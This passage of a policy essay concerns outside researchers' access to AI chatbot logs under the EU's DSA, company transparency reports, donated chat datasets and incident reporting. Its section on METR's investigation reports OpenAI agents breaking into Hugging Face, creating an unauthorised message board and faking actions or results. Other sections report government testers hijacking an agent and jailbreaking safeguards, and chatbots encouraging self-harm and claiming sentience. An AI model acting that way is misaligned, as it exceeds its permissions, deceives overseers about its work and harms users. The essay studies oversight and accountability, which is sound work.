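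Many projects could begin with only monthly counts, classifier scores and the outcomes of appeals. When researchers do need the text of conversations, a small sample is often enough. The biology project described earlier used 2,000 conversations. If each came from a different person, the sample would cover about one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's search users in the EU. A coordinator could reasonably approve access to a sample of that size in a secure environment, with names removed. Researchers would find it much harder to justify a request for every flagged chat, and hardest to justify one for linked histories covering months of a person's life.

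### Records deleted before the decision

The coordinator's deadline of 80 working days is 112 calendar days if there are no public holidays. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited 114 days for their answer. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, every log that existed when the researchers applied will be gone 82 days before the deadline. An application filed in the first week of January 2027 might receive a decision at the end of April, when the oldest surviving logs would date from the end of March.

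A dispute makes the delay much longer. The table adds up the maximum time for each step, assuming the company objects at every opportunity and gives access only after the mediation ends.

| Step | Maximum time | Calendar days since the application |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coordinator sends the reasoned request | 80 working days | 112 |
| Company asks for an amendment | 15 days | 127 |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 142 |
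| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days | 149 |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 177 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 233 |

These 233 days don't include public holidays, extensions, court cases or the time the company gets to prepare the data. If researchers wanted to study the six months before their application, the company would need to have kept its logs for almost 14 months.

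The effect on ChatGPT depends on the kind of record. OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to the monitoring logs for its API, which the designation probably doesn't cover. ChatGPT conversations normally stay in a user's history until the user deletes them, and OpenAI generally erases them within 30 days after that. Many saved chats would therefore still exist at the end of the procedure, but those that users had deleted would not. The loss can be substantial, as it was for the sample in the *New York Times* case, and people may be especially likely to delete a chat about something dangerous or embarrassing. If OpenAI deletes its classifier scores before the conversation, researchers could read the chat but not find out why the system flagged it.

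Under recital 21, OpenAI could respond to a request for deleted chats by showing that they no longer exist. The delegated act doesn't require a company to preserve anything while a coordinator considers an application. In its own investigations, the Commission can order a company to preserve documents, which researchers can't do. In January 2025, it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms.

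Researchers can partly avoid the problem by requesting future conversations, such as those from the month after approval. This would work for studying a common harm that is likely to continue, but not for investigating an election that had already taken place or a faulty model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. OpenAI would also know which month they were studying and could change its safeguards beforehand.

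The Commission could solve more of the problem by amending the delegated act. Once an application had passed a basic check, the coordinator could tell the company to copy a random sample of the relevant records and hold it until the decision. The company would delete the sample if the application failed. A sample of 20,000 chats would be ten times as large as the one in the biology project. Because the duty to keep the sample would be in EU law, it would also give the company a clear basis under the GDPR for the extra storage.

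Such a rule would have drawbacks. The company would learn about the study months earlier, though it could no longer alter the records in the sample. Some users would find that OpenAI had kept chats they had deleted, possibly for an application that the coordinator later rejected. The coordinator could exclude deleted chats, but the sample would then miss some of the conversations the rule was meant to save. A simpler improvement would be for companies to list each dataset's retention period in their catalogues, so that researchers at least knew what would still exist when they received a decision.

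### Who falls outside the law

Other chatbots with their own apps remain outside the procedure. The Commission most recently added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of designated services, according to an October update of Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Claude and Google's separate Gemini app aren't on the list. The DSA can still cover AI features inside a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years, long enough for even the slowest version of the procedure, but researchers can't use Article 40 to request it.

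The designation probably also excludes businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API, since it is based on ChatGPT's search function. Many agents run through the API, so researchers who want to study them still depend on voluntary access.

Vetted researchers must be affiliated with a research organisation, so a journalist, a commercial auditor or an independent expert wouldn't qualify alone. A nonprofit can qualify as a research organisation if scientific research is a main part of its work. Researchers don't have to live in the EU, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, but they must study risks there. A team investigating a death like Adam Raine's in the United States couldn't use Article 40 to obtain the conversations that preceded it. The team could use it only to study whether ChatGPT had caused similar harm to users in the EU.

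## What AI companies already show outsiders

Researchers can't yet use Article 40 to get data about ChatGPT, and the law doesn't apply everywhere, so outsiders depend on what AI companies choose to show them. Companies publish totals that almost nobody can check, reports on cases they selected, and usage statistics that sometimes come with downloadable data. A few government testers and independent investigators have seen much more, but little of it came from users' conversations.

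### Banned accounts and child-safety reports

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Earlier totals had changed much less, falling from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
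|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These totals don't show whether misuse increased, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. They can include people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Earlier reports mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy. The January report on the second half of 2025 used broader wording (Anthropic, 2026), but that change came too early to explain the jump in 2026. Anthropic may have gained users, improved its detection or removed many fake accounts, but outsiders can't tell which.

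The appeals leave just as much uncertainty. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, accepting that at least that many were mistakes. If the unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. But more than 96% of the bans were never appealed, and they may differ greatly from those that were. To narrow the range, someone would have to review a random sample of all the bans.

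OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of government requests for user data, including 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. It doesn't give a total for banned accounts or the number of cases OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative. The number of referrals would show how OpenAI's policy has changed since Tumbler Ridge.

Child-safety reports are easier to check because an outside organisation, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, receives them. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new images, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. This breakdown does not account for the other 254. The center can check a company's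 total against the reports it received, but not how many cases the company missed.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much abuse takes place. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives 947 reports from OpenAI in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 a year later, a 79-fold increase. But the number of items in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the average number of items per report fell from more than three to about one. OpenAI also warns that it may send several reports about the same user or item. Anthropic counted items in 2025 (5,005 in the second half) and reports in 2026, so its apparent threefold increase compares items with reports. Google publishes its total without specifying how many of the reports involved AI.

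EU law has made some figures more uniform. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) comes with data in the EU's required templates, which help outsiders compare services. The report covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. It found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of users, possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, some of whom may be in more than one group.

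*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions mental health as a subject on which OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic. Outsiders have few other figures on the scale of this problem.

OpenAI defined the signs with help from clinicians and used automated tools to find them. It cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, so its estimates could change considerably. If the tools wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. The tools could also miss people who describe their plans indirectly. Even expert labels would leave some uncertainty, because clinicians who graded the model's answers for the same project agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

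A weekly share also doesn't show how many different people are affected over a year. That number is somewhere between 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and more than 60 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could estimate it by linking each user's sessions. Outside clinicians could check the weekly figure by working in a secure environment to label a random sample of conversations, including some that the tools didn't flag.

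### Threat reports

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish reports on people they have caught misusing AI. A typical report describes who the attackers seem to be, what they used the model for and what the company did about it. In February 2024, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI reported on five hacking groups linked to governments. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly to work faster rather than to do anything new.

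These reports are more informative than totals, and outsiders can check some of the details. If a company publishes the web addresses or malicious software that a group used, security firms can look for them in their own data. But readers don't see the full conversations, so they can't judge how much the model helped. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it can only choose from those it detected.

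Anthropic's most systematic study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company matched their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, Anthropic recorded 13,873 actions involving 482 techniques, and the most common uses of AI were in preparing attacks.

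Anthropic says it chose these accounts because it had enough detail about what they did. That makes sense for a study of techniques, but it over-represents people who were active for longer before the company stopped them. The average account had about 17 recorded actions, whereas someone whose first request was blocked might have none. The study's percentages therefore describe the 832 accounts and not cyber misuse in general.

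The size of the excluded group is also unclear. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025, and the 832 selected accounts are about 0.04% of that. Most of the bans probably didn't involve cyberattacks, but Anthropic hasn't said how many did. If it published that number and added a small random sample of the cyber bans, readers could see how unusual the selected accounts were.

Anthropic shared some of the results with the telecoms company Verizon, which included them in its annual report on data breaches, so they reached more security teams. Verizon's report would count as an independent check of those results only if its staff had also examined the underlying records.

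### Studies of how people use chatbots

Usage studies usually start from a random sample, so they avoid the selection problem of threat reports. In September 2025, OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT, written with academic economists, that classified about 1.1 million conversations. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, and about 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

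Automated classifiers labelled users' messages, and none of the researchers read them. The researchers tested the classifiers against human labels on public conversations from WildChat. They also used a secure environment to analyse some users' jobs, and reported only on groups of at least 100 people. OpenAI released the results but not the conversations, so outsiders can't check whether the classifiers worked as well on private chats as on public ones.

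The study also left out deleted chats, banned accounts, under-18s and people who had opted out of model training. These exclusions protect privacy and hardly affect a study of ordinary use, but they are a serious problem for safety research because they remove many of the people who misused the product or were most at risk from it.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, matches conversations with Claude to a US government list of job tasks. It uses Clio, the system that groups conversations without showing them to analysts. Anyone can download the resulting data, such as the share of conversations devoted to each task. Economists can redo the calculations or combine the data with wages, but they have to trust that Claude matched each conversation to the right task. Wan and colleagues called Anthropic a leader in transparency about usage, partly because of this work.

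Usage studies could also supply the denominators that totals of bans lack, such as the number of people who asked about biology.

### Government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes access that the public does not get. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes the companies' work in 2025 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal safety monitors. Anthropic provided its models and the classifiers it uses to detect jailbreaks.

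The deeper access let testers find flaws that the companies had missed. The American testers found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's agent, which OpenAI's engineers at first considered useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with a known method of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. At Anthropic, government testers found a jailbreak so serious that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them.

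None of the items CyberScoop lists are users' conversations, so the institutes could learn whether an expert can defeat a classifier, but not how often it blocks a legitimate scientist or how many real attackers get past it. The companies also gave this access voluntarily and announced the findings on their own websites, so the public can learn that a flaw existed but cannot check whether the testers found others.

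### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done, and gave them an unusually close look at its raw records. Two were staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, presents their results and describes their access in detail.

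OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had created without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the hidden reasoning. The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data. They couldn't run the main model involved in the incident or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

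OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This search could miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later searched for any agent that had used the board and provided another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

The investigators then tested whether anything was missing. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 gives these estimates a margin of error of several percentage points, but it is large enough to rule out a gap as large as the one in Facebook's data. The test worked because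 the investigators could compare two sets of records, which readers of a transparency report can't do.

The agents had also faked actions or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Companies that keep agent records for research therefore need to store them where the agents can't change them.

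The three investigators couldn't read all the records, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes they didn't notice for some time. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Researchers with access to a large archive of flagged interactions would have the same difficulty, which they could reduce by reading a random sample themselves.

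OpenAI set limits on what the investigators could study. It chose the dates, from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms.

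The investigators protected themselves by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important without an acknowledgement in the text. One acknowledged deletion concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, information the company withheld as intellectual property. That information could help explain why the agents misbehaved.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the outside assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, so the mention doesn't mean they endorsed it. A reader commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after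 a plane crash, and suggested requiring it by law for severe incidents. Before the investigation, METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The investigation is a good example of how to study agents, but it had an advantage that most research on flagged interactions won't have. The transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests, not customers, so sharing them raised far fewer privacy problems. OpenAI might not be willing to show outsiders a user's chats about suicide.

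### Comparing companies

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies on the same 100 indicators, awarding a point for each piece of information a company discloses adequately. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the index, and the latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. The table shows the share of points that five of them earned on the subjects most relevant to flagged interactions.

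| Company | Usage data | Monitoring and incidents after release | Usage rules and enforcement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 60% | 57% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 71% | 60% |
| Google | 0% | 43% | 80% |
| Meta | 0% | 29% | 40% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 43% | 69% |

Companies are much more open about their rules than about what people do with their products. All 13 list the uses they prohibit, but none provides detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. The second column includes whether a company discloses security and misuse incidents, rewards people who report flaws, and protects good-faith researchers from legal action.

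A high score doesn't always mean that outsiders learn much. The business-software company Writer earned 100% for usage data, but the index can award a point even when a company only admits it lacks the information and names who has it. Writer and IBM both told the researchers that they lacked important information about how customers use their models. The index also doesn't measure whether what a company discloses is true.

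Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect stricter scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Microsoft was among those that declined.

Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something. In 2024, OpenAI described how its classifiers and reviewers detected misuse and when it warned, suspended or banned people. Its 2025 document for the o3 model contained much less about this. OpenAI's 2026 document for GPT-5.6 partly reversed that change by explaining the classifiers in detail and giving some of their error rates.

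### Reasons for withholding information

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the index's 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, such as the risk of helping competitors or attackers and the difficulty of measuring some effects.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold some technical details. Google argued that competitors could combine figures on computing power with other information to work out its methods. But a count of banned accounts by type of misuse would reveal little about how a model works. Anthropic already publishes its total number of bans despite competition.

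Publishing some details could also help attackers. If a company published its classifier's exact threshold, people could adjust their requests to stay just below it. Broader information is less dangerous. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts identifies the techniques attackers used without printing their prompts, and OpenAI has published the share of harmful cases that its classifiers catch. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, also describe how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues argued that disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security. Companies can still show government testers details that are too sensitive to publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

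Privacy is the best reason to withhold the text of conversations, but a weak reason to withhold large totals. If OpenAI announced that it had banned a million accounts for fraud, nobody could identify a user from that number.

Some figures are hard to measure, as OpenAI's estimates of user distress show. The best response is to publish the method and error rates with the estimate. A company should be able to count bans and successful appeals from its own records, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't explain leaving those figures out.

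Companies may also be worried about legal liability, though they are less likely to mention it. Wan and colleagues suggested that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people its product has harmed. Outsiders can test a company's stated reason by asking for the same information in a form that avoids the problem. If a company withholds conversations to protect privacy, it should be willing to publish totals or let vetted researchers read a small sample in a secure environment. If it refuses both, privacy probably isn't its main concern.

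## Research on conversations that users donate or publish

Researchers can read real conversations without a company's help if users donate or publish them. Some people use a free chatbot that records their conversations, some hand over their chat histories, and others share links to individual chats. Researchers have found detailed evidence in these collections of how chatbots harm people, but they can't use them to determine how common the harm is.

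### Free chatbots that record their users

The best-known collection is WildChat. In April 2023 Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, began offering free access to OpenAI's models on a website that required no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users in return consented twice to the collection and publication of their chats. Each record has a scrambled IP address and an approximate location instead of a name. Some users typed in personal details anyway, and the dataset's creators removed more of these after other researchers reported them. The newest version also leaves out some people who asked to be removed, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026).

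The latest release runs to July 2025 and has about 4.74 million conversations. The standard version leaves out 1.54 million of these, almost a third, as toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). This doesn't mean that a third of users wanted something harmful, because a few people or automated programs may account for much of the total. When the same study filtered about a million English conversations for repeated wording, it removed three-quarters of them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic and excluded data from after August 2024.

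Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected a million conversations with 25 models, now obsolete, in a similar way, but users consented only by accepting the website's terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations with personal details and kept harmful conversations for safety research. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.4% of the conversations, but the researchers found that it had missed many harmful ones. Visitors came to the website to test and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) links this purpose to adversarial and explicit prompts.

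Researchers who want to study refusals in these collections have to label them afterwards. *RAW* (2026) used language models to label 558,739 responses from both datasets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead gave 100,000 WildChat prompts to three current open models, which refused 2.3% to 4.3% of them. The prompts came from the version without toxic conversations, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models handle dangerous requests. Some studies also discard the conversations most relevant to safety. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, excluded immediate refusals and jailbreak attempts before drawing its sample.

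### Histories that users hand over

ChatGPT users can download their whole history and give it to researchers. Article 15 of the GDPR also gives users in the EU a right to a copy of their personal data. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used this right in *Bowling with ChatGPT* to collect 138,000 conversations from 300 people, whom they recruited online and paid $5 each. About half the donors lived in the United States, so the method also depends on OpenAI offering downloads outside the EU.

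The donors left out the file with their profile details. The researchers keep the chats on secure servers, don't share them, and plan to delete them within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors but prevents other researchers from checking the labels.

Donated histories are much better than WildChat for studying gradual change. Conversations in the donated set averaged 6 exchanges, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, and the average donor's history covered 714 days, compared with 2.2 days in WildChat. Donors also wrote most of these chats before they knew a researcher would read them, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start.

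Other projects remove private details before the data reaches the researchers. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected chats from 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, through a browser tool that let them review and redact the chats first. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used a program that removed names and email addresses on the donor's own device.

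### Links that anyone can open

Most chatbots let users create a web link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for such links and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They used software to mask personal details. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages and 3.2% of the chatbots' responses.

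A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, had 244,484 conversations from nine services in September 2026. Its maintainer approves each researcher by hand and makes them promise not to identify anyone. A cheap model screened the conversations, and a stronger one judged 6.15% of them harmful. Most of the flagged conversations involved misinformation. Only 483 were labeled as involving cyberattacks, and 326 as involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To estimate what the cheap model had missed, the maintainer had the stronger one review 2,000 rejected conversations, and it found one harmful case.

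Some chatbot conversations are public from the start. *@GrokSet* (2026) collected 182,707 threads in which people talked to Grok on the social network X, and replaced users' names with codes.

| Collection | Conversations | Period | Consent | Harmful content found |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | Apr–Aug 2023 | Terms of use | 5.4% of conversations |
| WildChat, latest release | 4.74 million | Apr 2023–Jul 2025 | Two requests before use | About 32% of conversations, with many repeats |
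| Karnam and colleagues | 138,000 | Dec 2022–Jan 2026 | Explicit, paid | Not measured |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 | Dec 2022–Feb 2026 | Explicit, paid | About one in five health conversations |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Public link only | 2.9% of users' messages |
| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 | 2022–Sep 2026 | Public link only | 6.15% of conversations |

### Long chats by people who became delusional

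*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harm in donated chats. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. One had died by suicide. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an old model.

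The researchers read samples of the chats and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a chatbot implying that it was sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 for each code, using the three previous messages as context. To test the model, people also coded 560 messages. The model agreed with the majority of coders 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, but agreement was far lower on some codes, with a kappa of only 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

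Two researchers also checked every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones.

The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% in one passage and 33.3% elsewhere, so neither figure is reliable.

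When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached to it may also have talked longer and received more affection. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Researchers would need such a group to learn which messages are warning signs.

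*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on chats from 18 of these people. Each model wrote its own replies at every step of 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages, and GPT-5.1 judged the replies. The original replies showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of cases, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This gap exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%, which is a fairer comparison.

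Some failures became more common in longer conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, a model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Moore and colleagues published the short excerpts after software and eight team members had removed identifying details. They withheld the longer versions because they couldn't reliably de-identify them. Outsiders can therefore repeat the main test but not the one on longer conversations.

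### Health advice to donors in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella looked for harm in the chats of people who hadn't reported any. They paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full ChatGPT histories and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or below.

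Gemini rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of the health conversations in each country as high-risk. Common problems included unsafe advice on medicines and failing to suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers then gave Gemini a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier chats and asked it to rate 5,657 of the conversations again. It now rated as high-risk about a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk. For instance, fitness advice that suits a healthy adult can harm someone who has had surgery.

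High-risk conversations became more common with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The scoring method may explain part of this, because a longer conversation has more chances to include one bad answer. One of the authors found a specific problem in each of the 128 high-risk conversations in a sample, but neither author was blind to the ratings in that check, and nobody estimated how many risky answers Gemini had missed. The study measured the risk in ChatGPT's advice, not whether anyone followed it or became ill.

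### Why these collections can't measure prevalence

People who donate their chats may differ from those who don't in exactly the way that matters. Suppose a share *p* of all users has experienced a certain harm, and they are *r* times as likely to donate as everyone else. The share of donors who have experienced it is:

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

If 1% of users have experienced a harm and they are five times as likely as other users to donate their conversations, 4.8% of donors will have experienced it. If they are only a fifth as likely, the figure will be 0.2%. Researchers see only the donors' figure and usually don't know how likely harmed users are to donate compared with others. Recruiting more donors reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias.

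Comparing donors with people who declined only partly shows how donated conversations differ from withheld ones. In the Character.AI study, people with lower well-being were more likely to donate, and the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for this. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found little difference in age, gender or ChatGPT use between people who donated their histories and those who didn't. But people of similar age and habits may still have had different experiences, and someone may withhold a history because of a single conversation.

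Malicious users have an especially strong reason not to donate their conversations. If nobody who plans a fraud with a chatbot donates their chat history, even a dataset from a million donors will contain no such plans. Some people publish jailbreaks, but they may be showing off a trick, and a serious attacker is unlikely to post evidence of an attack.

Shared links have a different bias because people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", according to the notes to *sharetrawl*. Its models flagged 10.4% of Grok conversations and 4.1% of ChatGPT conversations, but this doesn't show that Grok is more dangerous, because the two services made different kinds of chats public. The share flagged also depends on the classifier. On about two million messages in the collection, one classifier flagged 1.7% and another flagged 4.8%.

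None of these collections includes the company's own safety records. The files that Karnam and colleagues received contained conversations, shared links and users' ratings of answers, but no classifier scores, warnings or bans. Article 15 covers personal data in general, so a European user could argue that flags linked to their account are included, though OpenAI might object. For now, a researcher who finds a harmful answer in a donated chat can't tell whether the classifier missed it or the company saw the flag and did nothing.

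Even a complete ChatGPT history can omit much of a person's AI use. Chats the user deleted are normally missing, and 76.5% of the eligible donors in *AI-Assisted Submissions* also used another AI service, whose records the researchers didn't collect.

Donated chats can still show that a harm exists and how it develops, which helps companies and outsiders decide what to look for in the full logs. Moore and colleagues recommended that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers through secure repositories. The borderline cases could provide part of the comparison group that their study lacked.

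### Chats that became public by accident

A public link doesn't prove that the user wanted the public to read the chat. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations by August 2025. People had used the "share" button, perhaps to send a chat to a friend or to themselves, and Grok's website had published the links without warning them. The chats included medical questions and at least one password.

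ChatGPT users had to choose to make a shared chat searchable and saw a warning, but Google still indexed more than 4,500 chats, some highly personal. OpenAI withdrew the option that summer because too many people could share things by mistake. In July 2026, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found that Google's results included business plans and other documents made with Claude. Anthropic said that links to such documents become searchable only after someone posts them where a search engine can find them.

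Chats made public by accident are useful to researchers because the users weren't performing for a study and might never have agreed to donate. The same facts make it hard to justify using them. Yan and colleagues had ethics approval and described their 14,415 Grok chats as ones that users chose to share publicly, but some may come from people who didn't know their chats were public. *sharetrawl* deletes a conversation if someone in it asks, but removal requests are only a partial remedy because people who don't know that their chat is public won't make them.

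Researchers can reduce the harm by considering how each link became public. For many conversations, *sharetrawl* records where it found the link. A study could use links that people posted on forums and leave out those that came only from web archives or security scans, which may include links nobody meant to publicise. It could also drop any conversation whose link no longer works, since the user may have withdrawn it. For the rest, publishing counts and paraphrases is safer than quoting, because anyone could search for a quoted sentence.

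### Other people in a donated chat

Donors can consent only for themselves, but their conversations can contain information about other people. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges, or roughly 100,000 exchanges from 300 donors. In 2023, *Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, urged AI companies to make donation easier. It argued that chatbots avoid the privacy problem of social media, where a donated feed contains other people's posts. It also pointed out that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their prompts and the answers, but owning a text doesn't settle the privacy of the people it describes.

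Some of this information is very sensitive. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria concerned a dependent, such as a child. Those children had no say in the donation, and the record may still exist when they are adults.

Researchers cannot ask everyone a donor mentions for consent, and deleting every mention would ruin many studies. A chat about a violent partner, for example, makes no sense with the partner removed. Researchers can replace names with roles such as "my sister", keep the text in a secure environment and refuse to publish excerpts that describe someone else's illness or crime. Even then, anyone who recognises the donor could identify the sister, so researchers need to protect the donor's identity to protect hers.

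## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

An incident report describes a harm or near miss that somebody has noticed. The writer is usually a journalist, a victim or a researcher with no access to the company's logs, so the report seldom includes the conversation. Public databases collect such reports, and since January 2026 California has required AI companies to report the most severe incidents to the state. But the state keeps those reports confidential, and its law doesn't require companies to keep the related logs.

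### How an incident report differs from a log

A log records what the user and the model wrote, but usually not what happened afterwards. An incident report starts from the consequences, such as an injury or a financial loss, and the person writing it often has to guess what was said in the conversation. Researchers need both records to connect a conversation with a harm.

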